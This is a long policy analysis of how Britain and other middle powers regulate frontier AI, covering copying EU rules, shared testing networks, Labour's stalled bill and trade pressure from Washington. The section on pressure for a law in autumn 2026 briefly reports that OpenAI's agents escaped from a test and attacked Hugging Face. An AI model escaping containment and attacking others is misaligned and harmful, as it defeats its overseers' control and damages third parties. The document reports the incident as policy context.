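Testing a frontier model takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the model, and few governments have all three. If Chile used the EU's definitions, its regulator could in principle apply the AI Office's findings directly. This is the best safety argument for alignment, because it would give a small country protection it could not produce itself.

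Copying the EU's rules gives Chile no right to see the model reports that the AI Office receives. Incident reports also go to different parts of the EU system with no mandate to combine or publish them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Chilean regulators may learn more from California, which imposes weaker duties but requires developers to publish their frameworks and risk summaries.

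Shared definitions of incidents would help more quickly. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from several developers or countries. If thieves stole a model's weights in California and criminals then used the copy to attack banks in Kenya, the developer would know only about the theft and the Kenyan authorities only about the attacks. If both filed reports in compatible terms and exchanged them, someone could connect the two events and warn other countries. Each government could still set its own penalties.

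Common rules might also make evasion harder. For instance, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls between the EU's threshold and South Korea's, and a shared threshold would close that gap. *Middle powers in AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that middle powers could influence developers worldwide by simultaneously passing demanding rules for market access. That depends on whether the group is large enough for developers to comply rather than leave. Shared thresholds also do nothing about models that people can run on their own computers.

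### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht makes the strongest case against this approach in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026). He notes that only two countries develop frontier AI. Safety campaigners elsewhere have tried to influence those developers through domestic laws, treaties and proposed sanctions. Some supporters of laws like the AI Act say they only set conditions for entering a market. Leicht replies that if a developer can't afford to lose the market or make a separate product for it, the law regulates development in practice.

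Leicht argues that such attempts no longer work. If an EU rule became truly burdensome, a developer could ask the American government to threaten retaliation, and the EU would probably back down. Regulating foreign technology companies was easier when officials could build up rules quietly, before presidents and voters took an interest. He concedes that the Code's safety chapter is an effective tool, but doubts that it adds enough beyond SB 53 to justify the effort.

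He also thinks the attempts do harm, because American politicians can dismiss safety measures as European imports, and governments in middle powers come to see safety advocates as people who want to use the country's limited influence for a global cause. He would rather the advocates worked on defences against criminals who misuse AI, on jobs and tax revenue lost to foreign companies, and on national AI strategy. He and Dean Ball have since argued that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies (Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*). Reed, introducing an interview with him, reports that he also wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

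Leicht is right that a small state gains little by copying Article 55 into its own law. It could not force a foreign developer to hand over a model, and the staff it assigned to the task might do more good strengthening hospitals' computer security. It is too early to judge his prediction about EU enforcement, because the AI Office gained its powers only in August 2026. The American government was able to shut off two models within hours in June, which supports his view of who holds the power.

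He underrates the difference between the Code and SB 53, though. The Code covers more models, requires outside evaluators in most cases, and sets a minimum level of security, while SB 53 lets developers describe their own security measures. The EU's rules also matter as insurance. If Congress passed the draft that would suspend state AI laws, and that law blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the EU's would be the main binding rules on severe risk that still applied to American developers.

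Governing deployment also depends on information about development. A bank can check whether a chatbot gives customers correct answers, but not whether the model behind it can plan a cyberattack. A government can ask suppliers for that evidence when it buys AI systems, as Japan's 2026 procurement guideline does in its testing requirements. Leicht accepts such purchasing conditions if they apply equally to foreign and domestic models. Middle powers could therefore align on the evidence they ask for while following his advice on everything else.

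Most already regulate the users of AI more than its developers, as he recommends. They lack a link between testing and consequences. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A government could change that at home without claiming any power over the developer, for instance by barring its own departments from buying a model that its institute has found unsafe.

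### Copying weak, frozen or mistaken rules

A country that copies a law also copies its faults. Faveri and colleagues write that rule-makers who replicate existing rules simplify the regulatory landscape but entrench those rules, while those who write new ones may improve on them but add to the confusion. Leicht calls the AI Act a snapshot of the best and worst assumptions of 2023.

The compute threshold shows how a copied rule can go out of date. Developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power. The EU's AI Office can respond by designating a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A country that copied the threshold without that power would miss such a model. California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

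A government can reduce this risk by giving its regulator the power to update thresholds and by setting a date to review the law. It could also require test results, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and leave the test method to guidance that officials can change quickly. Both solutions need competent officials, and copying another bloc's rules was supposed to reduce that need.

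Uniform rules would also prevent governments from learning from differences between their laws. California's deception clause covers something that the EU's definition of an incident does not, and the EU's Code covers thefts of model weights that California's law leaves out. Illinois's audit requirement will soon show whether compulsory audits produce useful information. If every government had copied the EU in 2024, nobody would have tried these alternatives.

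CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its model to American states, because many of the same experts, campaign groups and companies took part in both processes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on reducing risk. Similar laws are therefore weak evidence that regulators have independently reached the right answer. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were absent, and describes the shared measures as a minimum that all sides could accept. A 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

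Governments can keep the advantages of both approaches by agreeing on how to describe a test or an incident while each decides what level of risk to accept. If one country's threshold proved too lax, the others could see the same evidence and correct it.

### Shared tests without a shared law

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already works in roughly this way. Governments founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and it now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network changed its name to reflect a narrower focus on the science of testing. The United Kingdom became its coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement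 and evaluation*).

Members of the International Network have run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Tests in English alone could miss failures that matter to users in Japan or Kenya. The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025). UK AISI's list of participants does not include the United States.

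The network finished its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, and members met in Seoul to discuss it. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it, evaluators should first define what they want to learn and choose tests that fit. They should then keep settings and scoring comparable with other tests, make a proper effort to draw out what the model can do, and keep logs so that others can trace errors. Drawing out the model's abilities matters because a careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

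A government can use these methods without changing its law or seeking anyone's recognition. If the institutes in Singapore and Canada test the same model in comparable ways, officials in Nairobi can read both results and decide what to do under Kenyan law. Members can also trust each other's measurements even if they disagree about acceptable risk.

The network's members don't all want the same things from it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its testing centre, CAISI, will use the discussions to advocate for American interests. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, so it sees more than most other members do. Nothing in the network's published guidance obliges it to share the results. China is not a member, though its open-weight models are popular in many of the countries that most need outside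 help with testing.

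## The United Kingdom's choice on AI rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after Britain left the single market. British ministers could therefore write AI rules without first deciding which EU ones to keep, a choice they had faced in finance, data and product safety. More than five years later, Britain has one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI models but no general law on AI.

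### Principles in 2023 and a promise in 2024

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, which were to apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software, for example, and the financial regulator to credit scoring. Ministers created no new regulator and gave the principles no legal force. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as less cautious than the EU in regulating AI but more willing than the US to address its risks.

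Officials can revise guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But under the white paper, nobody had the job of deciding whether a general-purpose model was safe before companies built it into their products. Sunak's government tried to address this by agreement with the developers. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Wired-Gov, the developers agreed to submit new models to the government's new AI Safety Institute.

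The agreement soon proved unreliable. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The Commons science committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained a similar commitment. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

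### The bill that never reached Parliament

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

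The government never introduced the promised bill, and the King's Speech of May 2026 left it out. In a House of Lords debate the following month, one peer said the government was hesitating because it feared slowing growth and believed regulation had damaged innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer argued that regulation and growth were compatible, and pointed out that ministers were already legislating on cybersecurity across the economy.

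Parliament has given ministers one relevant power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) found that they had not used this power by October.

Ministers have also disagreed about whether AI should be among the subjects on which Britain follows EU law. Adding it to food, emissions trading and electricity could give British developers a single set of rules, and perhaps a regulator at home whose decisions the EU would accept. But if Britain had already done so, it would have had to rewrite its law in July 2026, when the EU changed the AI Act, and could have expected complaints from Washington, which wants the Act weakened. The practical gain for software companies, which mostly assess their own products, would probably be small unless the EU also offered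 to share information and enforcement.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain tied itself more closely to the United States in September 2025, when the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit. The deal is a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and is not legally binding. On AI, the governments promised to cooperate on exports and on rules that favour innovation. They also promised closer work between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on measuring what advanced models can do.

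The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement from May 2025, which covers goods such as cars, steel and beef. Washington could therefore withhold AI cooperation over a disagreement about food. Ministers promoted the deal together with £31 billion of investment pledges from American technology companies, but those pledges are not in the text, so neither government can use it to enforce them.

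The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. American officials wanted faster progress on trade barriers, including British food rules, and objected to the digital services tax. The two governments later revived part of the deal.

Britain has charged a digital services tax since April 2020. It takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises roughly £800 million a year, mostly from American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that have such taxes with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips, so having one could affect a country's supply of computing power.

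Ministers have kept the tax, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Abolishing it would cost the Treasury a known sum every year, while the American side of the Tech Prosperity Deal consists of promises that Washington has already suspended once. Canada gained little by withdrawing its own digital tax. But the chips that British data centres need are worth far more than the £800 million the tax raises, and no other country could supply them in the same quantity. The tax dispute also gives Washington a pretext for pressure unrelated to how Britain regulates AI.

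### Pressure for a law in the autumn of 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 revived calls for an AI law. In the most important, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research funder after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Ten days later Parliament's human rights committee called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body covering the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

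Narayan did not rule out legislation. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, he wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But at Labour's conference shortly afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

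Lawyers quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) disagree with the legal half of that argument. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks a civil claim from the owner, but this is not a ban, and the developer can avoid the risk by buying licences. UK copyright law also does not cover training done abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. MPs were worried about foreign models used in Britain, which a limit on building models at home would hardly affect.

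### The clause in the cyber bill

In October the government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as energy and for the companies that supply them. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier.

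A rule like this gives Britain authority over a foreign developer through the developer's British customers, much as the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies whose systems are sold or used in the EU. But the clause is much narrower than the Act. As Smith describes it, it depends on a model's role in an essential service, so it might not cover a dangerous model that no such service uses.

Smith opposes the clause, arguing that it gives ministers very broad discretion and that they introduced it so late that both Houses had little more than a day to examine it. The complaint about scrutiny is fair, since Parliament would be deciding on its first real powers over AI developers through an amendment to a bill about something else. Smith also warns that regulation already delays model releases in Britain, but data protection law caused most of those delays, so they are weak evidence against inspections.

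### Guardrails for growth

Byrne's committee began a long inquiry into AI safety in October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with AISI.

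The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The report praises AISI but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

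The report lists ten gaps in British policy and calls for a regulator with the power to halt a model. It also proposes that the government combine five approaches: rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The committee argues that safety rules would promote growth because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output. These estimates of what widespread AI use might be worth are not evidence that regulation would increase that use, and a badly designed law could slow it. The committee also hopes that Britain could export AI assurance, the business of testing and auditing AI systems. Compulsory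 testing would give that industry customers at home.

### Burnham's principles and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, has focused mainly on an international agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he plans to use the year to negotiate a global code on AI, the "Manchester Compact". He explained his thinking to senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

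Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. It believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. Current safety methods had "significant limitations", it wrote, and nobody could reliably show they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI, but he also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry that month.

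He then proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". Several closely match what Byrne's committee had found missing from British policy.

| Subject | What the committee found missing | What Burnham proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Legal powers to get access to models, and independent checks on safety claims | Independent experts check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the labs |
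| Incidents | Mandatory reporting | Developers report incidents rapidly |
| Stopping a model | Power to restrict or halt its use | People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene |
| Open-weight models | Stronger safeguards before a release that nobody can reverse | Developers keep powerful models in the hands of "good actors" |

The committee wants Parliament to put such measures into British law, while Burnham offers his as the start of an international conversation. A G20 agreement would have a large advantage over a British statute, since the United States, China and the EU are all members, but it would be hard to get. The G20 works by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and the White House rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India earlier this year. Burnham said that leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him they wanted governments to intervene,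 which may help him in Washington. But an agreement could take most of 2027, and AISI's letter describes a risk that may grow faster than that.

### Would a law cost Britain its access to models?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a new law on frontier AI might do more harm than good. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports his concern that Britain could take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and said no single country could pass such a law by itself. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

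He argues that a British law could not control the risk because the developers are American and Chinese. This is largely true of dangers that arise inside a laboratory, and of open-weight models. He also argues that developers would respond to a testing duty by keeping their models out of Britain, but there is little evidence for this prediction.

The EU is the closest test case, since it already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. GovAI's study of model releases found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. Regulatory barriers seemed to affect image, audio and video tools more than text tools. In nine cases the main cause was unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.

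AI products have been delayed in Britain even though it has no AI law. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in Britain and the EU after launching elsewhere. The most serious loss of access came in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and Britain's restraint on regulation did not prevent it.

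Reynolds could still be right despite this evidence. The Commission could not fine developers during the period GovAI studied. A developer might also accept a testing duty to reach the EU's 450 million people but refuse a separate one to reach Britain's 69 million. Manufacturers made much the same calculation about UKCA, Britain's own product mark.

The failure of UKCA also suggests how to design a law that developers would be less likely to avoid. Britain could accept the tests and reports that developers already prepare for the EU's code, as it accepts the CE mark on a radiator. A developer that had paid for an outside evaluation to sell in France would then have little extra work for Britain. The main additional risk would be a British regulator's power to act on the results. Reynolds's argument is more convincing against that power than against a duty to test.

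### What AISI gets from voluntary access

British officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. AISI's access goes beyond what any customer gets. In its latest published cyber tests, two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network, and AISI ran them with their safeguards off to measure their full capabilities. Without that kind of access, AISI could have told the prime minister little about these dangers beyond what he could read in the companies' own reports.

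If sharing information could lead to a fine or a ban, a developer that willingly shares unreleased models might send only what the law required, and its engineers might talk less freely. Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping AISI as a research body and giving enforcement to another body, with limits on what the two may share. Some risk would remain, because the regulator would need some of AISI's findings to be effective.

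Voluntary access is also less secure than ministers' argument implies. It failed for some models in 2023 and 2024, when no regulator was threatening developers. Developers still decide which version of a model to share, when and for how long. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Washington might also restrict access if its secret testing framework limits what developers can show foreign governments. A British law could not override such a limit, but a treaty or a formal agreement with CAISI might.

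Ministers can also hardly avoid the question by doing nothing, because the clause in the cyber bill would already give the government power to inspect and test some foreign developers' systems. If the threat of compulsion drives developers away, the clause carries that risk too. If the government accepts that risk for models used in power stations, it needs to explain why a testing duty for the most capable models would be so much worse.

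### Setting terms for AI sold in Britain

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which answers the claim that only an international agreement would work. Britain cannot stop a company in San Francisco from training a model, but it can decide whether British companies and hospitals may buy that model and what evidence the seller must provide. Countries already set similar conditions for imported medicines.

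A medicines regulator that refuses a drug deprives patients of it, and an AI regulator that halted a model would likewise deprive British users of a tool their competitors abroad could still buy. Blocking access would then be the law's intended effect, at least for that model. Byrne's position requires ministers to accept such losses occasionally, when the danger is great enough. Reynolds seems to think the losses would be much wider, because developers would leave before any regulator had refused them.

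How much the British market matters to developers varies by customer. A company could give up British sales of a new video generator more easily than contracts with banks, insurers and the National Health Service. Parliament could therefore start with public purchasing, where the government can ask for test results in the contract. It would still need general powers to cover models that private companies use or criminals obtain, but it could see how developers respond to the purchasing terms before applying similar ones to everyone.

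### What freedom from EU rules has brought

Supporters of a separate British approach can point to the £31 billion of American investment, but nobody can say how much of it the companies would have spent anyway. Microsoft accounts for £22 billion, and about half of that is for running its British operations rather than building anything. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in the week of the deal, but had announced it in January 2024. Companies tend to add existing plans together into one large total for a state visit.

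There is also little sign that investors chose Britain to avoid the EU's AI Act. In February 2025, a week after the Act's first bans took effect, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The French total, like the British one, consists of pledges, and France has cheap nuclear electricity to offer, so the two totals do not show which rules investors prefer. But investors were clearly willing to pledge very large sums inside the EU.

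British and EU rules have not yet differed enough to have much effect. Because the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, a German company that makes hiring software does not yet bear the costs that its British competitor was expected to avoid. A British company that exports such software to the EU will have to meet those duties anyway. Only companies that sell solely in Britain will save money, and only if Parliament does not create similar duties.

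The availability of models is a clearer gain for Britain. Model releases have been delayed less often there than in the EU. GovAI attributes this mainly to how regulators behave, so the advantage would probably survive a British law on testing. Britain has also loosened its rules on automated decisions, within the limits that EU data adequacy sets.

AISI is the British policy with the most influence abroad, but Britain did not have to be outside the EU to found it. France, an EU member, takes part in the same international testing network. France cannot, however, write its own binding rules for developers of frontier models, because the EU's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise them. Britain could pass a short law covering only those developers, with testing, incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous release, but without the high-risk duties that have caused the EU so much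 trouble. Labour promised something close to that in 2024.

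## How other middle powers have chosen, alone and together

South Korea, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil have faced much the same choice as Britain. South Korea has a general AI law that places duties on companies, and Japan has one with hardly any. Canada's AI bill lapsed in Parliament, and Brazil's is still before Congress. Switzerland is changing its existing law to fit a treaty on AI and human rights.

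### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with votes from both main parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It borrows the EU's idea of heavier duties for riskier uses. Companies must manage risks, explain results and keep people in charge when they use "high-impact" AI in areas such as lending, hiring, health care and energy. They must also tell users when they are dealing with AI, and large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. But the act bans no uses outright, and its largest fine is 30 million won, a little over $20,000, which the government promised not to impose for at least a year.

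Some companies cannot tell whether the act covers them, because it applies to businesses that "provide" AI. At a Seoul seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with its own software. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants about the software (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A researcher from the National Assembly's research service said there that the act did too little to divide blame between developers and operators or to compensate victims.

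The government wants to clarify companies' duties before adding any. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee agreed to favour amending the act and other existing laws over writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Members of the Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The committee made exceptions for defence, which the act does not cover, and for misuse that threatens people's lives or basic rights and that existing law cannot deal with.

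South Korea has faced more American pressure over online platforms than over AI. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Seoul promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. It also pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington agreed to lower its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent, according to 정's *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까* (2026).

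A year later, the two governments disagree about whether Seoul has kept its promises. The White House says a fine on Coupang, an American-registered online retailer that does most of its business in Korea, broke the promise of fair treatment, according to Edaily's *쿠팡 과징금·온플법까지…美, 韓 디지털 규제 ‘301조’ 압박* (2026). On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs under Section 301, a law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. The official reason was excess manufacturing capacity, and total tariffs would stay within 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). But Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, reports that Washington could raise the tariff to 25 percent if talks break down or Seoul does not fully keep its promises. Washington is also considering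 a separate investigation of digital rules in South Korea, the EU and Australia.

American business groups have complained to the US Trade Representative about three Korean bills, on online platforms, telecommunications and delivery-app fees. The AI Basic Act is not one of them. The groups' wider charge of bias rests partly on *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), which found that the competition authority's average penalty on American firms was 21 times its average on Korean ones between 2016 and 2025. The ratio falls to three when cases about abuse of market power are excluded, and a simple average cannot separate bias from company size. South Korea has so far kept its AI law, but it has less freedom to write other digital laws.

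### Japan

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Ministers can investigate serious cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines, which makes it closer in this respect to Britain's 2023 principles than to the EU's AI Act. Japanese companies tend to treat ministry guidance as an order, so guidance regulates much of what statutes regulate elsewhere.

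Japan has put more effort into shaping international rules. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, publishing their limits and protecting them against theft. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round in 2025, including several leading American developers. Nobody checks the answers, so readers learn what companies are willing to say about their safety work but little about how well they do it. Some fifty countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the code.

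In 2025 Washington cut its tariff on Japanese goods to 15 percent in return for a promised $550 billion in investment. That October the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum supporting "pro-innovation" AI policy. Japan gave up little on AI by signing, because its law placed almost no duties on American developers.

### Canada

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Like the EU's law, it would have placed duties on riskier systems, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. But the bill left the definition of a "high-impact" system to later regulations, so companies and campaigners did not know which systems it would cover. It was still in committee when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended every unfinished bill. This happened before Donald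 Trump returned to office, so American tariffs were not the cause.

Mark Carney's government put less emphasis on regulating AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The November 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for public computing power. Canada also has a voluntary code for developers and an AI safety institute. In May 2026, CERRE still placed it among the countries that rely on guidance and existing law.

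About three quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, a far larger share than for any of the other four. Canada's clearest digital concession was withdrawing its digital services tax, which had nothing to do with AI safety.

### Switzerland

In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI rather than copy the EU's AI Act. It would change Swiss law only where the convention required it, mostly in the public sector. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that as of 28 October 2026 officials were still preparing the binding measures, which are meant to be supplemented by guidelines and voluntary commitments.

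Switzerland will host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 other members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty about severe risks from the most capable AI. The government partly shares the aim but rejected the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, had said in July that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In March both chambers of parliament backed a publicly supported sovereign digital infrastructure that the government had opposed, Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports.

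The EU buys about half of Switzerland's exports and has twice withheld recognition from Swiss industries, yet Switzerland did not copy its AI law. The Swiss may still have to adopt parts of that law if the EU adds AI duties to the product laws covered by the new treaty package. The United States pressed Switzerland more bluntly, with a 39 percent tariff in August 2025 that it agreed to cut to 15 percent three months later.

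### Brazil

Brazil's AI bill is the closest of the five to the EU's law. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans some uses, sets duties for high-risk systems, and adds more for general-purpose systems that could cause widespread harm. Fines would reach 50 million reais or 2 percent of a group's Brazilian revenue. The bill also goes beyond the AI Act by making developers pay copyright owners (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

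The lower house still had the bill in early November 2026. Its president, Hugo Motta, had put off the vote in June because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Deputies have meanwhile worked on narrower measures. In June, a committee approved a bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

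The United States opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in July 2025. It covers ethanol, deforestation, the central bank's payment system Pix, and digital trade, including the liability of online platforms for what users post. President Trump had already announced a 50 percent tariff that he tied to the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro. A law that made American developers pay Brazilian publishers would give the United States another grievance, which may make deputies more cautious. The known cause of the delay, though, is disagreement between the two chambers.

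| State | AI law | Closest model | Main outside pressure | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | General law in force since January 2026, with small fines | EU in structure, much lighter in force | American tariffs and complaints about platform rules | Some freedom over future digital laws |
| Japan | Promotion law without fines | Britain's principles | American tariffs | Little on AI |
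| Canada | None; the bill died in January 2025 | First the EU, now voluntary commitments | American tariffs | Its digital services tax |
| Switzerland | Changes to existing law in preparation | Council of Europe convention | American tariffs; EU control of market access | An easier case for EU recognition of its AI checks |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate, stalled in the lower house | EU, plus payment for copyright | American tariffs and trade investigation | Nothing on AI so far |

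### Trade, security or domestic politics

Trade with the EU does not explain which countries copied its AI law. Brazil copied it although it sends the EU only about a seventh of its exports, while Switzerland, which depends more on EU trade, did not. Trade with the United States fits somewhat better, since Canada depends on it most and has no AI law, but Canada's bill failed for domestic reasons.

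Security ties do not explain the different choices well either. Japan and South Korea both depend on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee, and both sell about a fifth of their exports to the United States. Yet South Korea's AI law imposes duties and fines, while Japan's imposes neither.

Domestic politics explains better than American pressure whether a country has an AI law at all. South Korea's two main parties agreed on a text, Canada's parliament ran out of time, and Brazil's two chambers have yet to settle their differences. The concessions countries have made owe more to American pressure, and have mostly been about taxes and platforms. Washington had little need to attack AI laws that were weak, unfinished or absent. Brazil will be a better test of American pressure if it passes its bill.

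Five cases cannot prove any of this. All five governments became more cautious about regulation around the time Trump returned to office, but so did the EU, and worries about growth would explain the shift just as well as fear of tariffs would. "Domestic politics" is also so broad a cause that it could explain almost any outcome in hindsight.

### Carney's argument at Davos

Each of the five has bargained with Washington by itself. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Carney argued that this was a mistake, because a middle power that negotiates alone with a much stronger one does so from weakness and ends up competing with similar countries to be the most accommodating.

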